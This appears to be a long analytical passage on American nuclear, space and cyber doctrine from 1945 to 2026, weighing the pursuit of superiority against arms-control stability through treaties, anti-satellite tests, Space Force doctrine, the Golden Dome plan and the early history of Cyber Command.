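Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos. The attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying it. The silo survives only if both fail, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the attacker destroys 91 per cent of the silos it targets.

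| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Silos targeted | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 455 | 0 | 545 |
| 3 | 667 | 1,000 | 910 | 333 | 90 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 910 | 800 | 90 |

If two sides have 1,000 missiles each and every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything disarms itself and leaves the victim with 545 missiles. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire a fifth of its force and end up with 800 missiles to the victim's 90. Each warhead destroys 0.455 of a silo on average, so each missile fired destroys about 0.9 missiles if it carries two warheads and about 1.4 if it carries three. The design of the forces therefore matters as well as their number. The calculation is the same for both sides, so two equal forces with ten warheads per missile give both governments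 a reason to strike first.

Even in this example, the victim's 90 missiles would still carry 900 warheads. Real forces also include submarines, so both sides would suffer badly in such a war. The victim might also save its missiles by firing them while the attacking warheads were still in flight, but a president would have only minutes to decide, based on a warning that might be false. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded test data into the American warning computers, and officers briefly saw what looked like a full-scale Soviet attack.

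### Why Washington accepted parity

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was the last serious confrontation in which the United States had a large nuclear lead. Moscow withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American ones from Turkey. Participants disagreed about how much the lead had mattered. Twenty years later six of Kennedy's officials, including Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wrote that conventional superiority in the Caribbean had been a critical factor, and that nuclear superiority had not. Paul Nitze, another participant, thought both had mattered. Brodie, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, saw the earlier crises over Berlin as evidence that Moscow was reluctant to push too hard.

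After the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet diplomat told an American negotiator that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. Soviet missile programmes were already under way, and around 1970 the Soviet Union passed the American total of 1,054 intercontinental missile launchers.

McNamara had decided against trying to stay ahead, largely because of the cost. He had at first favoured counterforce, attacking the enemy's weapons in preference to its cities, but under that policy every new Soviet missile required more American ones. The Air Force proposed as many as several thousand Minuteman missiles, and he settled on 1,000. He adopted the test of whether enough weapons would survive a Soviet attack to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society, which limited the number needed. The Pentagon estimated in 1968 that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 per cent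 of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry. Doubling the number would raise those figures to only 39 and 77 per cent.

President Nixon accepted the result in January 1969, when he said he preferred the word "sufficiency" to "superiority". By then both countries had satellites that could photograph missile silos, so they could check limits on launchers without the inspectors that governments had refused to admit in the 1930s.

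### The treaties of 1972

Limits on missile defence were the hardest part for many people to accept. When President Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967 and urged such limits, Kosygin was indignant, because he saw defences as saving lives. The worked exchange shows why they can also be dangerous. A defence that could not stop 10,000 warheads might stop the few that survive a first strike, which would make striking first more attractive. Each side could also defeat the other's interceptors by adding warheads, which generally cost less.

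Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Both governments had agreed to leave most of their people undefended. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze launchers of long-range land and submarine missiles for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers to America's 1,054, but it did not cover bombers, in which the United States was well ahead.

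SALT I also did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and the United States had begun putting three on each Minuteman III in 1970. American negotiators saw this as an advantage, which lasted until the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s, including the very large SS-18, which eventually carried ten. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world of multiple-warhead missiles. A later treaty, START II (1993), would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never came into force.

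### Counterforce after parity

American war planners never stopped targeting Soviet weapons. A 1974 directive called for limited attack options, and President Carter's 1980 directive put more emphasis on military and leadership targets. Peacekeeper missiles, which carried ten warheads accurate enough to destroy silos, entered service in 1986.

The planners feared that a president who could respond to a small attack only by destroying Soviet cities, and losing American cities in return, might do nothing, and that Moscow might count on that. They also reasoned that if deterrence failed, destroying Soviet missiles on the ground could save American lives. In 1977 the historian Richard Pipes argued that Soviet military writers expected to fight and win a nuclear war, which, if true, made American restraint look one-sided.

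The drawback was that planners could never say how many weapons were enough, because their targets grew with the enemy's arsenal. Weapons bought to limit damage also looked to Moscow like preparation for a first strike. Washington therefore lived with mutual vulnerability and wrote it into one treaty, while its targeting planners kept trying to escape it.

### Air superiority after 1945

Conventional air doctrine moved toward superiority instead. The F-15 first flew in July 1972, two months after the Moscow summit. The Air Force had designed it to win air combat, after disappointing results against North Vietnamese fighters.

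The 1991 war over Iraq showed the results of that investment. In the early hours of 17 January, American helicopters destroyed two radar sites on the Iraqi border, and strike aircraft flew through the gap while stealth aircraft bombed command centres in Baghdad. Other crews fired missiles that home in on radar signals, so Iraqi operators who switched on their radars risked their lives. More than a hundred Iraqi aircraft fled to Iran. Ten days into the war the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, declared air supremacy. The coalition flew over 100,000 sorties in six weeks and lost about 40 fixed-wing aircraft in combat. Its ground attack began on 24 February, and the ground war lasted 100 hours.

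Air superiority kept its value against Iraq because an air force can win a conventional campaign without stopping every enemy aircraft, whereas a defender against nuclear attack loses if even a few get through. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the United States did not have to worry that winning too quickly would provoke a nuclear strike.

Seeking superiority can conflict with stability when the opponent has nuclear weapons. The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that NATO's plans for a conventional war in Europe included attacks on radars and airfields that the Soviet Union also needed for its nuclear forces. Soviet leaders might have mistaken NATO's attempt to win control of the air for the start of a nuclear first strike.

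### The end of the limits

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, arguing that it prevented defences against missile attacks by terrorists and small hostile states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that START II no longer bound it. Both countries kept cutting their long-range forces for years, and the arms race that critics had predicted did not follow at once. But the withdrawal had slower effects, and when President Putin unveiled new long-range weapons in 2018, he presented them as a response to American missile defences.

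New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers. It also provided for inspections, which stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving strategic weapons without a treaty cap. This had also happened when SALT I expired in 1977, though both countries kept to its limits voluntarily while they negotiated, so the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* is slightly inaccurate in calling 2026 the first time since 1972.

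Putin had proposed something similar, a year of voluntary compliance. President Trump at first said it sounded like a good idea, then called New START badly negotiated and asked for a new treaty that would include China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that when the six months were up, there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in further proposals.

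Both countries could quickly deploy more warheads, mostly by putting them on missiles they already have. Each of the 400 deployed American land-based missiles carries one warhead, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that about half could carry three. If 50 empty silos were refilled, the land-based force could grow to as many as 800 warheads. Submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500, and bombers up to 800. Russia could add about 400 on land-based missiles, 200 to 300 on submarines and hundreds on bombers. In the worked exchange, attacking first becomes advantageous once each missile carries three warheads. Satellites can count silos but cannot see how many warheads each missile carries, which the inspectors used to check.

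American policy is mixed. Congress has funded the reopening of submarine launch tubes that the treaty had closed. But a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy may drop much of the damage-limitation mission, the current name for destroying or intercepting enemy weapons before they land. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, previewed the review in August, saying of China and the United States that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate", according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Successive American governments had refused to concede this to Beijing. Colby wants more short-range, lower-yield weapons for limited use in a regional war.

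Advocates of superiority hold the opposite view. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), they argue that threats to use small nuclear weapons are credible only if the enemy knows it would lose a larger exchange. An article for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces, adds that Washington must now judge its arsenal against Russia and China acting at the same time. Matching both would mean building more weapons, and either country could respond by building more too. Some strategists also worry that AI will help each side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles, which would weaken the forces that made parity tolerable.

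On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. China has more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), so China has little reason to accept equal limits. But Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The three presidents announced no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

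## Space, 1957 to 2026: from protected satellites to space superiority

The 1972 arms treaties depended on satellites that could photograph missile silos, so Washington and Moscow each had a reason to leave the other's satellites alone. American policy protected that arrangement for most of the Cold War. It turned towards superiority in 2001, back towards stability around 2010, and then towards superiority again. In September 2026 the United States announced that it had weapons in orbit.

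### Why satellites are easy to attack

A satellite 500 kilometres up travels at about 7.6 kilometres a second and circles the Earth in about 95 minutes. Gravity fixes its path, so an observer who tracks it briefly can predict where it will be tomorrow. Amateur astronomers do this with spy satellites. Moving out of the way takes a lot of fuel. Tilting an orbit by an angle θ requires a change in velocity of 2v sin(θ/2), where v is the satellite's speed, so a tilt of 10 degrees takes about 1.3 kilometres a second. Most satellites carry far too little fuel for that, even at launch.

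An attacking missile has an easier task because it only has to reach the satellite's height at the right moment, not stay there. Lifting a kilogram to 800 kilometres takes about a fifth of the energy needed to put it into orbit at that height, and the satellite's own speed does the damage. Jamming is easier still, because a satellite's signal is faint by the time it reaches the ground and a modest transmitter near the receiver can drown it out.

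Collisions also leave debris. A one-kilogram fragment that hits at 10 kilometres a second releases as much energy as about 12 kilograms of TNT. At an altitude of 300 kilometres, thin air drags most fragments down within months, but at 850 kilometres they can stay up for decades, endangering every country's satellites, including the attacker's.

Space is close to what Jervis called the doubly dangerous world, because attack has the advantage and weapons are hard to tell from harmless equipment. A satellite that can approach another to inspect or refuel it can also ram it. The attacker's advantage is weaker in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, where many warning and communications satellites sit, because a missile takes hours to get there. It is also weaker against the constellations of thousands of small satellites that companies have begun launching, such as SpaceX's Starlink, because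 an attacker gains little by destroying a few of them.

### Free passage for spy satellites

President Eisenhower needed to see inside the Soviet Union, which let few foreigners travel freely. Every state controls its own airspace, but in the 1950s no rule settled whether that control reached into orbit. In 1955 his National Security Council approved a small scientific satellite, partly because a harmless flight over other countries would set a precedent for spy satellites. The Soviet Union set that precedent first, in October 1957, when Sputnik crossed dozens of countries and no government protested. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the Americans a good turn.

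In May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In August the first successful Corona satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The low American estimate of Soviet missile numbers in September 1961 relied on Corona's pictures. Satellite reconnaissance helped the United States more than the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union was the more closed country, so American presidents had little wish to start a contest in shooting down satellites.

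A test in 1962 showed that a nuclear explosion was a poor way to attack an enemy's satellites while keeping one's own. On 9 July the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The burst put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away. It also filled low orbits with fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped, and the radiation damaged or disabled at least six satellites over the following months. They included Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, and Telstar, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test.

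In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water. By then the Soviet Union was flying its own spy satellites and had stopped demanding a ban on them. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and from claiming territory in space. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, missiles that only pass through space, or ground-based weapons that shoot at satellites. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), the treaty addresses other weapons only through a preamble that emphasises peaceful use.

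The 1972 agreements went further by barring each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means" of verification, mainly its photographic satellites. The ban protected satellites only while they were being used to check compliance with the treaties, and it did not stop either side from building weapons that could hit them.

### Small programmes and failed talks

Both superpowers built anti-satellite weapons, but on a small scale. From 1964 the United States kept a few Thor missiles with nuclear warheads on Johnston Island in the Pacific, mainly in case the Soviet Union put bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty reduced that danger, and the Air Force retired the missiles in 1975. The Soviet Union developed a satellite that manoeuvred close to its target and exploded, and tested it about 20 times between 1968 and 1982. The weapon could reach only low orbits and usually needed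 more than an hour to catch its target.

In the 1960s, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much to gain from attacking the other's satellites. Satellites mostly watched nuclear forces and gave little direct help to armies and fleets. Destroying them would not have won a battle, but it would have alarmed a government that could no longer see whether missiles were coming.

That changed in the 1970s, when Soviet radar satellites began tracking American warships. President Ford approved a new non-nuclear anti-satellite weapon in January 1977, days before he left office. President Carter kept the programme going as a bargaining chip and proposed talks. Delegations met in Helsinki in 1978 and in Bern and Vienna in 1979. Soviet negotiators wanted to keep the right to act against satellites they considered hostile, such as ones that broadcast foreign television into their country,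 and did not want to protect the satellites of third countries like China. They also wanted limits on the American space shuttle, which could in principle remove a satellite from orbit. The Pentagon wanted to keep a weapon that could destroy the satellites watching its ships. The talks did not resume after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

Verification would have been difficult even with more goodwill, because any long-range missile or manoeuvring spacecraft might serve as an anti-satellite weapon, and photographs could not show which ones would be used that way.

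### Reagan's shield and the 1985 test

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers and interceptors in orbit that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty, which limited each side to one small defended site, also banned the testing and deployment of missile defences in space, so a full system would have ended the treaty.

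SDI made limits on anti-satellite weapons harder to negotiate, because any weapon able to hit a warhead can also hit a satellite. A warhead appears at short notice and is in flight for about half an hour, while an attacker can calculate a satellite's path weeks ahead. Moscow proposed a ban on weapons in space and declared in August 1983 that it would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons there. The Reagan administration refused the ban because it would have stopped SDI too.

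On 13 September 1985 an F-15 fighter climbing steeply over the Pacific fired a missile that destroyed Solwind, an American scientific satellite about 555 kilometres up that was still returning data. The collision produced 285 pieces large enough to track, the last of which stayed in orbit until 2004. Congress banned further tests against objects in space that December, and the Air Force cancelled the weapon in 1988.

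In 1985 Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's arms control adviser, said a missile defence was worth building only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than the enemy would spend to overcome the addition. SDI's orbiting weapons did badly on both counts, since the enemy could shoot at them or build more missiles. The United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI by the time the Clinton administration closed it in 1993.

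### The first turn to superiority, 2001 to 2006

The 1991 war with Iraq made satellites more valuable to armed forces. Soldiers used GPS, the American satellite navigation system, to cross desert without landmarks, and within a decade pilots were using it to guide bombs. This gave enemies a reason to attack satellites in a conventional war.

In January 2001 a commission that Congress had set up to examine the management of military space concluded that war would come to space, as it had to land, sea and air. Its chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, had left two weeks earlier because President-elect Bush had chosen him as defence secretary. The commissioners warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor" and cited the 1998 failure of one commercial satellite, which cut off service to about 80 per cent of American pagers. They wanted the president to have the option of putting weapons in space.

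No country had tested an anti-satellite weapon against a target in orbit since the American test of 1985. The commission was reacting instead to American dependence on satellites, which supported two opposite policies. A country that depends heavily on satellites has the most to lose if nobody can protect them, which argues for being able to fight in space, but it also has the most to gain from a ban on attacking them. The commission and the Bush administration preferred being able to fight in space because they doubted that anyone could enforce a ban.

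The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 also ended the treaty's ban on missile defences in space. In August 2004 the Air Force published *Counterspace Operations*, its doctrine for fighting in space. It applied the model of air warfare to space, with offensive and defensive operations to win "space superiority". Possible targets included launch sites, ground stations, radio links, satellites and the services of companies in third countries. In 2005 the United States cast the only vote against a yearly UN resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Bush's National Space Policy of 2006 claimed the right to deny enemies the use of space and opposed new treaties that would limit American freedom there.

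### China's test and the language of stability

On 11 January 2007 a Chinese missile destroyed Fengyun-1C, an old Chinese weather satellite about 860 kilometres up. The test created the largest debris cloud on record, with more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track and, by an early NASA estimate, at least 35,000 pieces a centimetre or more across. Most of the tracked pieces were still in orbit fifteen years later. Older American plans for missile defence are a more plausible influence on the test than the 2006 policy, because China had already test-flown the missile in 2005 and 2006.

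The United States showed a similar ability in February 2008, when a Navy ship destroyed a failing American spy satellite with a missile defence interceptor. The government said the satellite's toxic fuel might endanger people on the ground. The interception was only about 250 kilometres up, and nearly all the debris fell out of orbit within months. Engineers only had to modify the interceptor's software and sensors, which supported the old Soviet argument that missile defences are also anti-satellite weapons.

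A year later an active American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided by accident, adding about 2,000 tracked pieces of debris. President Obama's National Space Policy of June 2010 called the stability and sustainability of space a vital American interest and said the country would consider arms control proposals that were fair and verifiable. The Pentagon's 2011 strategy described space as "congested, contested, and competitive" and made safety and stability its first objectives. Debris had given Washington a reason for restraint that did not depend on trusting China, because even a fight the United States won in low orbit could leave that orbit unusable.

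The stability language lasted only a few years. In May 2013 China launched a rocket almost to geostationary height. China called it a scientific experiment, but American analysts suspected a test of a weapon that could reach the satellites on which the United States relied most, including those that warn of nuclear attack. From 2014 Russia positioned a satellite near commercial communications satellites. Obama's officials asked Congress for about $5 billion over five years to protect American spacecraft. The return to superiority therefore started before President Trump took office, although his government named it and created a new armed service for it.

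### The Space Force writes its doctrine

In June 2018 Trump called for "American dominance in space", and Congress created the Space Force in December 2019. The new service had to justify being separate from the Air Force. *Spacepower*, its first doctrine publication, appeared in August 2020 and described space as a place where forces fight, as well as one from which they support other forces. It listed offensive operations among the service's skills but also called for its members to promote responsible behaviour in orbit.

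General Chance Saltzman, who led the service from 2022, offered a more cautious theory in 2023 under the name "Competitive Endurance". It held that space forces should avoid being surprised, deny an enemy any benefit from attacking first, and counter the enemy's satellites without ruining the orbits everyone uses. Saltzman wanted to spread work across many satellites so that an opening attack would achieve little, which is Schelling's argument about protected missiles applied to spacecraft.

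The U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighting* (2025) turned these ideas into a guide for planners. It calls achieving space superiority the service's "formative purpose". The Space Force's definition goes beyond the joint one by also requiring a force to deny the enemy the freedom to operate in space and to protect soldiers, ships and aircraft from attacks that rely on satellites. Under that definition, a country whose satellites are all safe may still lack space superiority if enemy satellites can find its ships.

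According to the planners' guide, enemy satellites endanger American forces if both sides can use space freely, but if neither can, the Americans lose more because they rely on space so heavily. The aim is therefore to keep American use high and enemy use low. The guide also describes mutual denial, in which neither side can control an orbit but either can spoil it, and gives a debris field as the clearest example. It warns that efforts to win superiority should not "completely jeopardize" the long-term safety of space, which is a fairly weak restriction. It also concedes that superiority everywhere and at all times will probably be elusive.

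Offensive actions include strikes on satellites in orbit, jamming or hacking of the links between satellites and the ground, and strikes on launch sites and control stations. Many of these effects are reversible. For example, a jammed satellite works again once the jamming stops. Defensive measures include escort spacecraft, decoys, manoeuvres, hardening and spare satellites.

Parts of the guide are in tension with Competitive Endurance. It says that destroying enemy anti-satellite weapons before they are used makes defence easier and frees forces for other attacks. This is true, but the same reasoning led Douhet to advocate bombing airfields and LeMay to plan on striking first. The guide also warns that rules of engagement that are too strict could make personnel hesitate. In a crisis, hesitation might be the safer error, because a satellite that drifts towards another may be attacking it,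 inspecting it or malfunctioning.

One passive defence the guide suggests, putting communications for battlefield units and nuclear forces on separate satellites, would help stability. Some current satellites carry both, so an enemy who jams one to stop an infantry brigade may also cut a link to nuclear bombers, and Washington might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Posen identified the same danger in NATO's air plans.

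The guide also notes that, because of the speeds and distances in space, spacecraft depend on highly automated systems that reduce the role of human decisions. It calls for detailed analysis of how and when people should interact with these systems.

### Rival proposals for limits

In response to American superiority, China and Russia presented a draft treaty in February 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating body in Geneva, and revised it in 2014. It would prohibit states from placing any weapon in orbit and from using or threatening force against other countries' space objects. China and Russia argue that the Outer Space Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction, and that a binding treaty should close this gap before an arms race makes agreement impossible.

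US administrations of both parties have rejected the draft. They object mainly that it would not stop a state from developing, testing or stockpiling ground-based anti-satellite weapons, which China had shown it could use a year before it proposed the treaty. The draft also leaves verification to a later protocol. Its definition of a weapon depends partly on purpose, which is hard to judge in a spacecraft that could either repair a satellite or break one. A state could also build orbital weapons, keep them on the ground and launch them quickly after leaving the treaty.

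These are strong objections to the text but weaker reasons to avoid all negotiation, since American diplomats could have offered amendments to cover ground-based weapons. For years Washington did not propose a binding alternative, partly because limits on interceptors would also restrict its missile defences. China and Russia would also have had trouble with such a treaty, since their proposal would have blocked the weapons in which they feared an American lead and left their own best weapons unrestricted.

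In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites about 480 kilometres up, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. Astronauts and cosmonauts on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their docked spacecraft. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the ground, sea or air. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9. China and Russia voted against, according to the Arms Control Association.

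The promise not to test anti-satellite missiles destructively fitted American doctrine well. The United States had shown in 1985 and 2008 that it could hit a satellite, so it gave up little knowledge by stopping. It also had more satellites than anyone else, and debris threatened all of them. The promise does not cover jammers, lasers, cyberattacks or weapons in orbit, and it allows the military to build and use the missiles. Chinese and Russian diplomats complained that it was selective. But it is easy to check, because radars in several countries would detect a new cloud of debris, and it restricts the one kind of test that endangers everyone's satellites. A superiority doctrine can be compatible with limits of this kind when they protect the domain itself.

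Limits on nuclear weapons in orbit should be the easiest to keep, since the 1967 treaty already bans them. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Such a weapon would make some military sense against constellations too large to shoot down one satellite at a time, but detonating it would repeat the damage of Starfish Prime among thousands of satellites. Moscow called the accusation a "ruse", according to Meduza's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed a space* (2026). In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution from the United States and Japan that reaffirmed the ban, while China abstained. Russia then proposed a resolution against all weapons in space, which failed on a seven-to-seven vote, with the United States opposed.

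### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, against attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". This reversed the position American governments had taken since leaving the ABM Treaty, that their defences were meant for small hostile states and did not threaten Russia's or China's ability to retaliate.

The most ambitious part of Golden Dome would put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. A rising missile is an attractive target because it is slow, bright and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But satellites in low orbit cannot stay above a launch site. Suppose, generously, that an interceptor can reach a missile up to 1,000 kilometres away in the few minutes before its engines burn out. A circle of that radius covers about 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, so about 160 interceptors spread evenly over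 the globe would be needed to keep one within reach. Ten missiles launched together would require 1,600, and two shots at each would require 3,200. A constellation designed around particular countries could need somewhat fewer. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) gives a number of the same order.

The same arithmetic means the system would do badly on Nitze's test. An enemy who adds one missile at the same site forces the defender to add 160 interceptors, or 320 to take two shots at it, and to replace them every few years as their orbits decay. The enemy could also destroy a few interceptors just before an attack and launch through the gap. Cheap launches and mass production have improved the defender's position a good deal since the 1980s, but the defender must still add many interceptors for each new missile.

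The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a Golden Dome system that fully met Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said that his version would cost $185 billion over ten years. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) makes clear that these figures are for different systems. In September 2026 Guetlein said that a stage due by 2028 would connect existing defences to protect against attacks by small hostile states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A stage using newer technology would follow by 2035.

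The narrower goal should worry Moscow and Beijing less, because neither would rely on a few missiles to retaliate. But Russian and Chinese planners also have to think about 2035, and the concern behind the ABM Treaty, that even an imperfect defence helps whoever strikes first, still applies. China has more reason to worry because its arsenal is smaller.

Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, made 20 agreements with 12 companies for orbital interceptors in late 2025 and early 2026. All 12 companies passed a set of ground tests by August, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Congress provided $5.6 billion for the interceptors in 2025, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September 2026 that a further $18 billion for Golden Dome was unlikely to pass.

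### Weapons in orbit

On 18 December 2025 Trump signed *Executive Order 14369*, "Ensuring American Space Superiority" (White House, 2025). It calls superiority "a measure of national vision and willpower" and applies the word to Moon landings, private investment and nuclear reactors as well as to defence. This usage is closer to dominance than to the limited control that Space Force doctrine describes. The order also called for a space security strategy within 180 days, including a plan to detect and counter nuclear weapons in orbit.

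The Washington Times reported in February 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set the goal of dominating in space and that the Space Force was deploying three satellite jammers. In August General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, said his command needed "credible, acknowledged kinetic and non-kinetic fires" to restore deterrence, according to Defense Daily. His two highest priorities were weapons for use in space and ways to counter large constellations in low orbit.

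On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, who also oversees the Space Force, said the service had "on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend American forces. He gave no details. Victoria Samson, a specialist in space security quoted by Meduza, thought they were probably electronic warfare equipment rather than weapons that strike their targets. General Douglas Schiess, the new head of the Space Force, attributed the disclosure to Russian and Chinese advances (Novelly, 2026, *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit*).

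The disclosure is meant to deter attacks, since a secret weapon cannot discourage an enemy who does not know about it. Bingen (2026), in *Space Superiority and the Military Tools to Secure It*, argues that credible military options in space strengthen deterrence and preserve the American advantage. Advocates also stress that defending American satellites does not stop an enemy from using its own satellites to aim missiles at American troops. China's growing fleet of spy satellites makes this urgent in the Pacific. "You can't run away from a bully forever," General Gagnon of the Space Force said in TWZ's *China's growing armada of spy satellites*.

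A recent attack illustrates the argument. CNN reported that Russia gave Iran satellite intelligence before a missile attack on an American base in Saudi Arabia on 27 March 2026. The attack wounded 12 service members and destroyed a radar aircraft. The case also shows how the policy could go wrong. The satellites were probably Russian, so to stop them the United States would have had to jam or attack the satellites of a major nuclear power while at war with Iran.

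Samson thought that the announcement would harm American security, because Washington would now have to accept the same statements and actions from China and Russia. Both governments accused the United States of fuelling an arms race and called for a space free of weapons, according to Ynet's *US reveals it has deployed weapons in space* (2026). Their complaint is somewhat self-serving, since both have destroyed satellites with missiles, and American officers said in 2025 that Chinese satellites had been practising "dogfighting" in low orbit. But Meink's announcement made it easier for China and Russia to argue for a treaty to other countries.

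US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, declared space superiority over Iran during the 2026 war. Hoffman (2026), in *What Is Space Superiority?*, found that the declaration means different things under joint doctrine and Space Force doctrine, and that neither settles who may make it or what evidence it requires. American commanders do not say that they have won in space generally, and Whiting admitted in September that the Space Force "still has a long way to go" in targeting enemy satellites.

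## Cyberspace, 1991 to 2026: from deterrence and norms to constant operations

American doctrine for cyberspace, like its doctrine for space, has moved between seeking superiority and seeking stability. The Pentagon chose superiority in a classified strategy in 2006, but for roughly the next decade presidents kept close control of cyberattacks and negotiated rules with rivals. In 2018 US Cyber Command began operating continuously against foreign hackers, and critics warned that this would cause escalation. Researchers have examined parts of that warning using incident records, surveys and wargames.

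### Information superiority and the 2006 strategy

Cyber Command traces American digital defence back more than 50 years, according to WTOP News' *America 250* (2026), but the doctrine of superiority took shape after the 1991 war with Iraq. Coalition aircraft bombed Baghdad's telephone exchanges and command centres on the first nights, and Iraqi generals later had little idea where the main ground attack was coming from. In *Joint Vision 2010* (1996), the Joint Chiefs of Staff made "information superiority" the foundation of future operations. They meant the ability to collect, process and pass on information without interruption while exploiting the enemy's information or denying its use. This closely resembles Douhet's idea of command of the air.

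The Pentagon's networks were easy to enter. In a 1997 exercise, a team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, broke into military systems with tools that anyone could download. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, the Pentagon found real intruders in its unclassified networks. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

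In December 2006 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs signed the classified *National Military Strategy for Cyberspace Operations*. It treated cyberspace as a domain and made military superiority there the goal. It argued that offensive operations would let American forces take the initiative, but conceded that enemies had the same opportunity.

### Cyber Command and the years of restraint

In 2008 a worm spread from an infected flash drive into classified networks of US Central Command, and the military took more than a year to remove it. Defense Secretary Robert Gates responded by ordering a single command to both defend and attack networks. Cyber Command started work on 21 May 2010, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive (2018). It was at first part of Strategic Command, and its commander also ran the NSA. In its first public cyber strategy, in July 2011, the Pentagon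 declared cyberspace an operational domain, a label that Libicki rejected the following year. Most of the strategy's initiatives, however, concerned protecting networks and working with companies and allies.

The United States did carry out attacks in these years. Around 2009 and 2010 a program called Stuxnet, which American and Israeli agencies reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It also spread to ordinary computers around the world. Security researchers took it apart and published how it worked. Hackers linked to Iran later flooded the websites of American banks with traffic.

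In October 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive, which Edward Snowden leaked the next year. It required the president's approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. Caution made practical sense because Americans relied on networks more than their rivals did and any attack could give others a technique to copy.

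The Pentagon's April 2015 strategy took the same approach. It sought cyber options that could "control conflict escalation" (quoted by the Cato Institute) and committed the department to exhausting network defence and law enforcement before resorting to a cyber operation. In its vision statement that June, US Cyber Command also described deterring or defeating strategic threats as part of its task.

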